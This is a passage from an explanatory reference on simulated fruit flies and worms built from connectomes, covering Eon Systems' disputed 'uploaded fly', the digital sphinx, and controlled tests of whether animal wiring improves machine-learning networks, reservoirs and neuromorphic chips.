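FlyWire's map is little help with the third stage because it stops at the neck. The motor neurons for the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, which has roughly 15,000 neurons. Circuits in the cord turn commands from the brain's descending neurons into coordinated movements. A modeller who has only the brain map must invent a substitute for everything downstream of the descending neurons.

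Newer maps fill part of this gap. In September 2026, Janelia and Google released version 1.0 of a male fly's connectome, with more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord (Ferreira, 2026, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*). Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulation. Simulations of nerve-cord wiring have begun to show how a fly might produce the rhythm of walking, and in one of them a circuit of three neurons was enough to produce it. But the map still doesn't include the muscles, so researchers have to work out separately which muscles each motor neuron controls.

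The nerve cord may also control more of a fly's movement than a brain-only model allows for. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map in which local circuits control parts of the body and central brain regions influence them only weakly. Wilson, one of the researchers, suggests that the central regions may act as supervisors. The team inferred this from anatomy and has not yet tested it in flies. If this is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out most of what controls a fly's movements.

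### Two fly bodies

Modellers can choose between two detailed, freely available fly bodies. One, NeuroMechFly, comes from Pavan Ramdya's laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL and takes its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its second version, described in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024), adds vision, smell, sticky feet, rough terrain and feedback to the brain about the body's movements. In one demonstration, the simulated fly uses a visual network constrained by the connectome to follow another fly.

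The second body is flybody, from Janelia and Google DeepMind. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it by taking a female fly apart, imaging the pieces under a microscope and reassembling them in software. The model has 67 body parts and can move in 102 independent ways. It can both walk and fly. Because the wings beat around 200 times a second, simulating flight requires the physics engine to advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond. On one processor core, simulating flight takes about 42 times as long as the flight itself, and simulating walking takes about seven times as long as the walk.

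A simulated body needs a controller, a program that determines what every joint does next. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained theirs by imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, in this case real flies on video. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* classes imitation learning as a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions.

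The controller for walking is an ordinary artificial neural network. At each step it receives a steering command, which specifies how the body's position and orientation should change, and signals about balance and limb positions. It then sends commands to the joints. Training rewarded the network for matching the body's path and the leg positions in the video. The group used 13,000 clips of walking flies, about 64 minutes in all, and roughly a billion simulation steps. The flight controller was trained on only 43 seconds of video, but a built-in generator supplies a regular wingbeat, and the network adds corrections.

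The resulting simulated fly walks and turns much like a real one, although it doesn't use a connectome. Its movement looks natural because the network learned from films of flies. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, systems that learn complex movement by exploration alone can move unnaturally. Attaching a brain model to a controller trained on films will produce natural movement whether or not the brain model is any good.

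Vaxenburg and colleagues say the controller's networks do a job similar to the nerve cord's but are not meant as exact models of it. They also warn that the signals sent to the joints have no biological meaning, since muscles do not work like the simulation's motors. Only the resulting turning forces are roughly comparable to those in a fly.

Work on the bodies has produced some tools that AI developers can use. To simulate a fly's wings and feet, Vaxenburg and colleagues added models of air forces and adhesion to MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used to train simulated robots. Both are now general features that other projects can use. Wang-Chen and colleagues also propose using NeuroMechFly to develop robot controllers. These contributions are modest, and they come from studying the fly's body, without using the connectome.

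### What Eon Systems built

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. In early March 2026, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted the announcement *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), and millions of people saw the claims.

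Two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked. Eon had joined three published models: Shiu and colleagues' brain simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The company calls the result "an integration effort". Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

Eon Systems' software repeatedly calculates the brain's response to the latest sensory input, simulates the body for 15 milliseconds, and then updates the input. The company concedes that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours. In the brain model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross a synapse, so it could pass through eight neurons in a row before the body reacted. A real fly would beat its wings three times in that time.

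Eon's software reads only a handful of neurons to find out what the brain model is commanding:

| What the fly does | What the software reads |
|---|---|
| Walks forward | The descending neuron oDN1, which sets the speed |
| Turns | The descending neurons DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Cleans its antennae | Descending neurons for antennal grooming, including aDN1 |
| Eats | Motor neurons of the proboscis, chiefly MN9 |

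A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which act in groups. The company also experimented with the giant fibre, which triggers escape, but the fly in the video does not flee.

When virtual dust lands on the fly's antennae, the software activates touch neurons there, the activity spreads through the brain model, and the grooming neurons fire. A controller that has learned to imitate a grooming fly then moves the legs. Walking works the same way, with a slightly modified NeuroMechFly controller. The brain's wiring therefore helps determine when the fly grooms or turns, but the controllers determine how its legs move.

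Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. An observer can infer a lot about where the car will go from these controls without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but much of a fly's nervous system corresponds to the engine, and emulating the fly requires copying that part too.

Eon chose the strengths of the links between brain and body by hand and describes the choices as somewhat arbitrary. They include how fast sensory neurons fire in response to a taste and how sharply the body turns at a given level of DNa02 activity. The original brain model has no baseline activity, and Eon has not explained what keeps oDN1 firing while the fly walks.

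The software calculates activity in the visual model and passes it to the matching neurons in the brain model, but this activity has so little influence on what the simulated fly does that Eon Systems calls it "decorative." The simulated fly instead finds food by following invisible taste cues. Real flies taste only what they touch and rely on smell to find distant food, but the Berkeley brain model handles smell badly.

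Most of the other limits Eon states come from the brain model. The simulated fly cannot learn, and it has no hunger, arousal or mating state to change how it responds to the same stimulus. The company also says that its results do not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does, and that a broad range of behaviour will probably require learning and more recordings from real flies.

### The dispute over "upload"

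In an announcement much bolder than the technical account, Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Andregg did acknowledge that Eon could not trace the motor neurons to their muscles, because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

He also said it had "91% behavior accuracy". Neither Andregg nor the technical account explains the figure, but it matches the overall accuracy Shiu and colleagues reported for the brain model without a body. If the figure comes from there, it does not measure how accurately Eon's fly behaves.

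Neuroscientists objected to the claim and to the lack of evidence for it. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School told The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that Eon should have compared the fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. "Also, the fly does not fly," he said. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report, the code and the simulated environment so that other scientists could check the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the model lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths. That is a little harsh, since the model has estimates of both, but nobody has measured the true strengths.

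It is also unclear which animal Eon is supposed to have uploaded. The brain's wiring comes from one fly and the body's shape from another, while the visual model repeats an average circuit across the whole eye. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks nobody should ever speak of an "uploaded animal", because even a perfect emulation of the brain would leave out the rest of the animal.

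Some of the criticism came from people who had advised the company. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a long-standing supporter of uploading, wrote that his most important advice to Eon was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The company ignored it. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), another adviser, the economist Robin Hanson, reposted Hayworth's comment. A third, Anders Sandberg, was more positive and said that seeing what worked and what didn't would be informative.

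Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put the criticisms to him. He acknowledged that the fly was not a perfect replica but argued that uploading comes in degrees. On that view, Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024, since Eon added a body but did not make the brain more detailed. Shiu conceded more than Andregg, telling The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

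The episode bears on the worry about spillover because Eon says it hopes to find ideas AI could use. Andregg lists discovering "intelligence algorithms" that evolution produced as one of three benefits of emulation. The embodied fly has not led to any such discovery. The team built it from published parts and added only the links between them, which are specific to flies and were set by hand.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

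An experiment soon supported the objection that natural movement can hide a bad brain model. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues had been working since December on a simulated fly body controlled by a worm's nervous system. They named the hybrid the digital sphinx, after the mythical animal with parts from different species. They posted the results about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and *eLife* published the study later in 2026.

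Brunton's team connected three components. The fly's body has 148 sensors. The team combined their readings with random weights and fed the result to 82 sensory neurons in a simulation of the worm's 302-neuron connectome. They did not train this network. A separate artificial network, the decoder, then took the activity of the worm's motor neurons and converted it into commands for 42 actuators, the simulated motors in the fly's legs. In symbols:

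a = D(F(R × s))

Here s is the set of sensor readings, R the random weights, F the worm's network, D the decoder and a the commands to the legs. The team trained D with reinforcement learning to make the fly walk, and left R and F fixed.

The simulated fly walked realistically, but its brain came from a worm, which has no legs, and its senses were wired to that brain at random. Whatever the system learned about walking must therefore be in the decoder. The worm's network only had to pass on enough information about the body for the decoder to use. Machine-learning researchers call this approach reservoir computing, in which an output layer is trained on top of a fixed and often random network. The sphinx therefore doesn't show how worms or flies control their movements, and Brunton's team built it to make that point.

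Eon's critics also suggested that a random network might do as well as the fly's connectome. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia who worked on both flybody and the trained model of fly vision, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley made a similar argument about small networks and said the sphinx would let researchers ask whether a randomly connected one could do the same. Both were untested predictions, since the sphinx's brain has the wiring of a real animal. Outsiders could not easily test them on Eon's fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was already available, but not for the link to the body.

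How far the sphinx counts against Eon depends on how Eon built that link. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. The two accounts may partly agree, since imitation learning is usually a kind of reinforcement learning. Brunton's team trained a decoder on the brain model's output, but Eon does not describe doing this. Eon chose which neurons to read based on fly experiments that had linked them to particular actions.

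That difference means the wiring affects some of the fly's behavior. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights in the brain model, sugar almost never made MN9 fire. With shuffled wiring, Eon's fly would probably fail to eat when it reached the banana, unless somebody readjusted the links. But its walking would look just as natural whenever the walking neurons happened to fire. So Turaga is probably right about walking, but a random network would be less likely to choose the right action at the right time.

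### Judging a simulated animal

The most useful fact to establish about a demonstration of this kind is which part of the system learned the behaviour. If somebody trained a controller or decoder on the behaviour in the video, then the behaviour is evidence about that training, and the connectome may have contributed very little.

In September 2026, within days of the male fly connectome's release, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used all 166,700 neurons to move a fly around the game Minecraft. Other people soon had the fly playing Doom and trading bitcoin. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said it could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw. Other people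 had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the whole system through it, which in Mineault's view made the connectome "beside the point".

Peter Wang worked on one of these projects with the entrepreneur Nico Christie. In a post quoted by Ferreira, he wrote that they had found neurons that could let the fly navigate by rapidly changing the strengths of its synapses, which current language models don't do. The connectome cannot have supplied the rule for changing those strengths. AI researchers have also experimented with such "fast weights" since the 1980s, so the general idea is not new to them even if flies do navigate this way.

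A second check is to replace the connectome and see what changes. The replacement could be a shuffled version of the same wiring, a random network or the wiring of another animal. It could also be a few lines of code that make the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tastes sugar and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that Eon's demonstration cannot rule out such a script, partly because the virtual world is so plain that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no general objection to Eon's goal.

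Each replacement network needs its own training and tuning, as in Liu's tests of fly circuits. Deleting part of the network, as in the BAAIWorm study, is a weaker test. Researchers have properly compared at least one walking controller built on the fly's connectome with rewired and random networks, and it learned with less practice than they did. But a network can learn quickly without working as a fly's brain does.

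The strongest evidence would be a correct prediction of something nobody trained or adjusted the model to do. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests looking in the brain model for patterns of activity known from living flies. One candidate is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the animal turns. If that patch appeared in a simulated fly trained only to walk, and moved correctly as the fly turned, it would be hard to attribute the result to the walking controller.

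Eon has suggested a way its fly could supply this kind of evidence. Researchers would give an embodied model sensory input, note which descending neurons become active, and use the result to predict what those neurons do. Biologists could then activate the same neurons in living flies with light, as Shiu and colleagues did to test their taste predictions, and see whether the flies move as predicted. A controller trained on videos of walking could not make these predictions, because it has no information about what any particular neuron does.

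## Testing whether an animal's wiring improves a machine-learning network

Some researchers use connectomes as ordinary artificial neural networks and train them on tasks that flies and worms don't do, such as recognising handwritten digits, solving chess puzzles and adding numbers. If an animal's wiring improved these networks, AI developers could copy it even if nobody understood why it worked.

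### Four steps for judging a claim of spillover

The field has no agreed standard for deciding when such a result counts as spillover, so the four steps below are this reference's own proposal.

1. State the principle without mentioning the animal.
2. Trace it to a connectome, or to a simulation built from one.
3. Compare it with control networks, and with a standard method that has the same number of parameters, the same training data and the same computing budget.
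4. Look for AI developers who use it.

Copying a whole connectome into a network does not give AI a general principle, but the connectome could still be useful as a dataset if the copy worked well. Tracing an algorithm's origin matters most when people credit it to the fly or worm. AI borrowed from neuroscience long before anyone had a fly connectome, and brain emulation research did not produce those borrowings. Developers take time to adopt new networks, so a lack of use is weak evidence against a network released last month and stronger evidence against one that has been public for years.

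A connectome-based network needs to be compared with control networks, to test whether the animal's particular wiring matters, and with a standard method, to test whether an engineer would gain anything by using that wiring. Both comparisons are necessary because a connectome-based network can outperform every control and still do worse than a small conventional network.

### What each control rules out

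| Comparison | What it keeps | What follows if the real wiring wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random sparse network | The numbers of neurons and connections | Size and sparsity alone do not explain the result |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Nor does having a few highly connected neurons |
| Shuffled weights | Exactly which neurons connect | It matters which connections are strong |
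| Standard network | Parameters, data and computing budget | An engineer might want to use it |

To make a degree-preserving control, a program picks two connections at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with connections from A to D and from C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. After enough swaps, little of the original pattern remains.

Rewiring a network to make a control usually also reassigns its weights, so the original network's lead over the control combines the effect of the wiring with the effect of where the strong connections are. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, separated these effects using maps of 200 adult human brains that show connections between regions instead of neurons. When they gave the real wiring the same kind of shuffled weights as the controls and averaged over many shuffles,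 its lead fell from 0.98 to 0.70 standard deviations of the controls' scores. With two other common ways of assigning weights, the weights accounted for more than half of the lead.

In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) found another hidden change caused by shuffling. Park evolved simulated foraging animals for 600 generations, some with a compressed version of the fly's brain and others with shuffled brains. In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the smell receptors' output goes straight to the neurons that command movement. Degree-preserving rewiring raised that share to more than 10%.

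Park found no difference in fitness averaged over the whole run, but by the end the animals with shuffled brains were ahead. When Park rewired only the interior of the brain and kept every connection that left a sensory neuron or reached a motor one, the difference nearly vanished. Adding shortcuts from smell to movement to the fly's own wiring raised its fitness in all ten repeats. The usual control had therefore measured the value of a shortcut in this task. In a task where shortcuts do harm, it could wrongly favor the fly's wiring.

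### A lead that disappeared

Lappalainen and colleagues did not compare their trained model of fly vision with a network of the same size and sparsity but different wiring. Dhiman (2026) made that comparison in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, using their released software. All the networks had the same number of neurons, trainable parameters and connections (about 1.5 million) as the original model, and the task was to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman measured the error after five rounds of training.

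| Starting parameters | Control network | Control's error minus the fly network's |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the fly's wiring | Random, equally sparse | +0.1841 |
| Random, the same for both | Random, equally sparse | −0.0020 |
| Random, the same for both | Degree-preserving | +0.0003 |

In the first comparison, the fly network had an error of 0.514 and a random network of the same size and sparsity had an error of 0.698, but both started with parameters that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random values, the fly network no longer had an advantage.

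The fly network had also appeared far less active than the random network, with a mean activity of 0.656 against 1.861. Lower activity could save energy. But most of that difference disappeared with the fairer start, and the degree-preserving control was slightly less active than the fly network.

Dhiman's result shows that an apparent advantage was false, but it does not show that the wirings learn equally well. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten rounds, compared with about 250,000 for Lappalainen and colleagues, so they had probably learned almost nothing. The networks had to output the cosine and sine of the direction. Always answering zero for both would give a mean squared error of 0.5 per number, close to the errors Dhiman reports. The degree-preserving controls also kept at least two-thirds of the fly's original connections, because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps and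 each swap changes two connections.

### A fly's brain as a walking controller

A better case for the fly's wiring comes from a project that uses the whole FlyWire map to move a simulated body. Its first version, flyGNN, appeared in 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, reports that the network could start walking, walk straight and turn, but does not compare it with other networks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the later version, FlyGM, which can also fly, and compares it with other networks.

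FlyGM divides the neurons into sensory, internal and output groups. The state of each neuron is a list of 32 numbers. At every time step, a small trained network compresses 1,253 readings from the flybody simulation, including joint angles and images from the eyes, and passes the result to the sensory neurons. The states then spread through the connectome:

M = W × H

new state of neuron v = f(M_v, η_v)

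H contains the neurons' current states and W contains the signed synapse counts, which stay fixed, so M is the weighted input to each neuron. A trained function f, shared by all neurons, computes each neuron's new state from that input and η_v, a list of 32 trained numbers specific to neuron v. These numbers let neurons respond differently to the same input. Another trained network converts the states of the output neurons into commands for the body.

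Jin and colleagues trained FlyGM to imitate flybody's walking controller, an ordinary neural network, and then refined it with reinforcement learning. They compared it with a version rewired so that each neuron kept the same number of connections, a random sparse network, and a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network. On the sharpest turn, the error in body angle was 8.29 degrees for FlyGM, 13.55 for the rewired network, 13.90 for the perceptron and 125.36 for the random network.

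The comparison with the rewired network was uneven because FlyGM used real synapse counts and signs, while both control graphs gave every connection a strength of one. Jin and colleagues also tested a version of FlyGM with equal connection strengths, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Speed and turning rate | FlyGM | FlyGM, equal strengths | Rewired, equal strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm/s, straight | 4.96° | 4.91° | 7.84° |
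| 3 cm/s, straight | 5.57° | 5.90° | 7.77° |
| 3 cm/s, 4 rad/s | 6.36° | 6.93° | 9.72° |
| 3 cm/s, 7 rad/s | 8.29° | 11.00° | 13.55° |

On the sharpest turn, the fly-wired network's lead over the rewired network falls from 5.26 degrees to 2.55. It still leads in all four conditions, so the fly's wiring seems to help with orientation. The wiring does not help the simulated fly stay on its path, since the rewired network had the smaller position error in two of the four conditions.

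It is unclear why the fly's wiring helps. FlyWire's map lacks the nerve cord, so FlyGM uses the brain's wiring to control walking, which in a real fly depends largely on other circuits. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, although in Shiu and colleagues' model, bitter tastes suppressed feeding only when glutamate was treated as inhibitory. A network with so many connections of doubtful sign is unlikely to control walking the way a fly does. Park's result suggests a more mundane explanation, that rewiring the comparison network changed its routes from sensory to output neurons. A control that kept those routes would test this.

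The comparison with ordinary networks is less complete. By a rough count, the perceptron has fewer than half a million parameters, while FlyGM has about 4.5 million in its lists for individual neurons alone. Those lists do not explain FlyGM's lead, because without them its error on the sharpest turn was still only 9.17 degrees. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM takes longer per step and uses more memory than perceptron controllers. FlyGM also beat five standard graph networks, but these were much smaller because the team matched them on the memory of one graphics processor. Nobody has yet shown that FlyGM would do better than ordinary networks given the same amount of computing, and it learned to walk from an ordinary network that could already walk.

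### Digits, chess and sums

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network from the wiring of the brain of a fly larva a few hours old, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept every connection at its measured strength and trained only two layers, one that feeds data into the network and one that reads the answer from its output neurons.

The larval network classified 98% of images correctly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A perceptron with the same number of trainable parameters and a fixed random middle layer scored 97% and 52%. Yu and colleagues did not test a shuffled or rewired connectome, so the difference could come from the larva's wiring or just from having feedback loops, which the perceptron lacked. Both CIFAR-10 scores are poor by engineering standards, as ordinary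 image networks passed 90% more than a decade ago.

Two of their other experiments suggest that the exact wiring was not very important. In one, they enlarged the network to up to five times its original size by adding artificial neurons, connected at random to match the larva's general statistics. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, even when four-fifths of the neurons were artificial. In the other, they fed images into one kind of sensory neuron at a time. With few training examples, 26 neurons that serve breathing did better than 29 that serve sight, which would be odd if the network were using the larva's visual circuits. According to the full title of *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the same connectome's gross response comes from the number and strength of each neuron's connections, while the routing of inputs comes from its exact wiring.

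The chess results are harder to interpret. A version with 232,912 trainable parameters solved 59% of puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. A larger version with about two million parameters beat an equally large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. When Yu and colleagues let the larger version search six moves ahead, it solved 91.7% of puzzles and beat a transformer with nine million parameters.

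However, the transformer ran without searching ahead, which is the traditional way for a computer to play good chess. The larval network also received the board through a trained encoder, which is itself a neural network. In the smaller version, the encoder's input already marked which moves were legal and which captured a piece. A test that kept the encoder but removed the connectome, or replaced it with a random network, would show what the connectome contributed.

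In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained one number for each connection in the new male fly connectome. They compared this network with degree-preserving rewirings, which keep each neuron's number of connections but change which neurons it connects to. The network with the fly's wiring got 92.8% of unfamiliar sums right, against 67.9% for the rewired networks. In matching scenes to descriptions made from 100 words, it scored 61.6% against 44.2%.

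These are large gains over a proper control, on tasks unrelated to flies. They don't show an advantage over standard methods, since calculators already add perfectly and language models handle far more than 100 words. The result would matter more to AI if the fly's wiring also learned faster than an ordinary network with the same number of trainable connections.

### When the wiring matters but does not help

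In *What Survives on Real Drawings*, Kuklev (2026) froze the trained fly-vision model and used it to recognise hatching, the patterns of lines that mark materials on a building plan. The software moved each patch of the drawing across the simulated eye, which turned the spacing and angle of the lines into flicker that a motion-detecting circuit could respond to. Every comparison network received the same 721 points of light.

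| Method | Accuracy on new drawings |
|---|---|
| Fly circuit, frozen | 83.5% |
| Moving photoreceptor signals, without the circuit | 89.4% |
| Small networks trained on the task | 97.1–98.0% |

On an earlier set of drawings, rewiring the fly circuit cut its accuracy from 85.7% to between 50% and 59%, so the wiring mattered to this model. Some of that loss may come from the problem Dhiman found, if the rewired circuits kept parameters fitted to the original wiring. But removing the circuit improved the result. The useful part was moving the image across the eye, which computer-vision researchers already knew as active vision.

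Kuklev also tried to find walls on the plans with a model of the whole male connectome. The model scored 0.619 for overlap with the true walls and took about two hours to train. A conventional network with almost the same number of parameters scored 0.905 and trained in under three minutes.

The fly model's one success was on 14 real production drawings, where a version with 1,876 trainable parameters scored 0.505 for precision in finding walls, against 0.415 for a conventional network about 200 times larger. However, 14 drawings is a very small sample, and all the models did badly on them. In the hatching test, scanning noise also hurt the conventional networks more than the fly model. But the photoreceptor signals alone held up even better than the fly circuit, so the robustness probably comes from freezing the model and moving the image, not from the connectome.

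Random wiring can work better than a fly's. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained a model of the fly's brain to tell circles from stars, and it was right 64% of the time. When they rewired each neuron's outputs at random across the whole brain, accuracy rose to 70%. The random networks had many long connections, so signals reached most neurons within the model's three steps.

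The fly's wiring outperformed only those controls that also kept its distribution of connection lengths. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the wiring is efficient for the amount of wire it uses. That is only partly right, because one of their random networks had the same total length of wire, in fewer and longer connections, and still beat the fly. In software, a long connection takes no more computation than a short one, so a developer has no reason to give up performance for shorter connections. A chip designer might, since wires on a chip take up space and energy, but chip designers already know the advantage of short wires without a connectome.

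### Connectomes as fixed reservoirs

Reservoir computing, the approach behind Brunton's digital sphinx, leaves the connectome untrained and trains only a readout of its activity. In the common type called an echo state network, the activity x of the neurons changes at each step according to the equation:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) × x(t) + α × tanh(W × x(t) + W_in × u(t) + b)

Here u is the input, W_in spreads it across the neurons and b is a fixed offset. The leak rate α determines how fast old activity fades. W is usually a random sparse matrix, but a researcher can replace it with a connectome.

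The first results with flies were encouraging. *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network* (Morra, 2022) found that a fly-based reservoir predicted chaotic signals either more accurately than a random one or with less variation between runs. *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction* (Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues, 2025) found that a reservoir using only the most connected neurons in the adult brain was less prone than a standard one to overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data instead of the general pattern. But according to Bertamini and colleagues, shuffling the weights on the fly's wiring had the same effect as randomising the wiring, so the reservoir's behaviour doesn't depend on the wiring diagram alone.

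Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough controls, using the worm's wiring, in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*. They measured how well each reservoir remembered and transformed its inputs under 96 combinations of settings, such as leak rate and input strength. Shuffling the worm's connections, its weights or both raised average performance, but the real network's performance varied less from one setting to another, so it would need less tuning.

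Even that benefit may have a mundane cause. Before each test, researchers multiply W by a constant so that its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly activity feeds back on itself, has a chosen value:

multiplier = chosen radius ÷ original radius

If shuffling halves the original radius, every weight in the shuffled network ends up twice as large as it would have been. In Churchland and colleagues' experiments, networks with a smaller original radius performed better and were more sensitive to their settings. The researchers could not separate the effect of the worm's wiring from that of this multiplier. An engineer might get the same steadiness from a random network with smaller weights.

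Human connectomes give similar results. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* reports no significant difference between human and random wiring in reservoirs evolved for 3,000 generations in six tasks. In *Brain connectivity meets reservoir computing*, reservoirs with real wiring and conventional random weights did as well as standard ones, as long as the wiring had some randomness.

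Bertamini and colleagues found that networks based on the connectomes of 524 newborn babies outperformed rewired versions of themselves, even after the correction for weights. But an artificial small-world network, in which most units connect to their neighbours and a few have long-range links, did as well or better. Small-world wiring is a genuine principle, but anyone can describe it without studying an animal, and researchers already use it in reservoirs.

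### The fly connectome on a brain-inspired chip

Hardware could benefit from connectomes even if AI models do not. A team at Sandia National Laboratories put Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain on Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip whose design imitates some features of neurons. Each chip has 120 small processors that store connections next to the circuits that use them. The processors exchange messages only when a simulated neuron fires.

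Memory was the difficulty because some fly neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, more than any one processor could store under the team's first scheme. That scheme needed 20 chips and an artificial limit of 4,096 inputs per neuron. A second scheme saved memory by sending more messages and fitted all the connections onto 12 chips, although the team still had to cap the strength of about 1,100 connections.

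| Activity | Conventional simulator | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 0.012 s |
| All neurons firing at 0.5 Hz | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s |
| All neurons firing at 40 Hz | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 4.8 s |

In the sugar experiment, Loihi 2 simulated one second of activity 82 times as fast as the conventional simulator with the same time step, and about 356 times as fast with coarser steps. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, Loihi 2 was only between two and three times as fast.

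The size of the speedup also depends on which conventional simulation is used for comparison. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* reports 4.4 seconds for its own conventional simulation, whereas Shiu and colleagues had reported about five minutes on a single processor thread. The paper gives timings for two conventional simulators but none for graphics processors, which run most AI.

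Based on its work running the fly connectome on Loihi 2, the team suggests that chip designers plan for neurons with very uneven numbers of inputs, and that future chips handle connection delays where a signal is sent instead of where it arrives. The team also proposes using conventional processors for the busiest brain regions. These remain suggestions, and would mainly help people simulate brains. Loihi 2 already sent messages only when neurons fired, so that principle did not come from the connectome.

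There is little sign that any of this work has led to a product AI developers could copy. Three of the people behind the larval network list a company, Pomegranate Intelligence, among their affiliations, and Kuklev tested the fly-vision model on commercial drawings. But neither paper describes a system that customers use.

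## Tracing AI algorithms back to fly and worm circuits

Networks that copy an animal's whole wiring diagram have given AI developers little they can use. Some researchers instead study one small circuit, work out what it computes and write that down as a method anyone can program. Two such methods are well known in AI research. Fly hashing adapts the fly's sense of smell to search large databases, and liquid networks grew out of simulations of a reflex in the worm. Engineers can use both without referring to the animal, so both pass the first of the four steps for judging a claim of spillover, but their origin is harder to settle.

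### How a fly tags a smell

A fly rarely meets exactly the same smell twice, so whatever it learns about one smell has to apply to slightly different versions. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, described how the fly's smell circuit manages this in three steps:

1. An odour activates about 50 types of receptor neuron. Each type passes its signal to projection neurons in its own cluster, called a glomerulus. The circuit also scales the signals so that their average is about the same for strong and weak smells.
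2. The projection neurons connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six projection neurons, which Dasgupta and colleagues took to be a random selection.
3. A single inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. The hundred or so that keep firing are the odour's tag.

If a fly gets sugar or an electric shock along with an odour, it learns to approach or avoid odours with that tag. Similar odours produce similar tags, so the fly applies what it learned to them too.

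Computer scientists already had a name for this kind of operation. A hash function turns an item, such as an image, into a short code. With an ordinary hash function, two almost identical images get unrelated codes. Locality-sensitive hashing is designed to give similar items the same code, or similar ones, so that a program can look for similar images by comparing codes instead of whole images. In the usual definition, a randomly chosen hash function h is locality-sensitive if there are two distances, r and a larger R, and two probabilities, p₁ and a smaller p₂, such that for any items x and y:

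Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p₁ if x and y are at most r apart

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ p₂ if x and y are at least R apart

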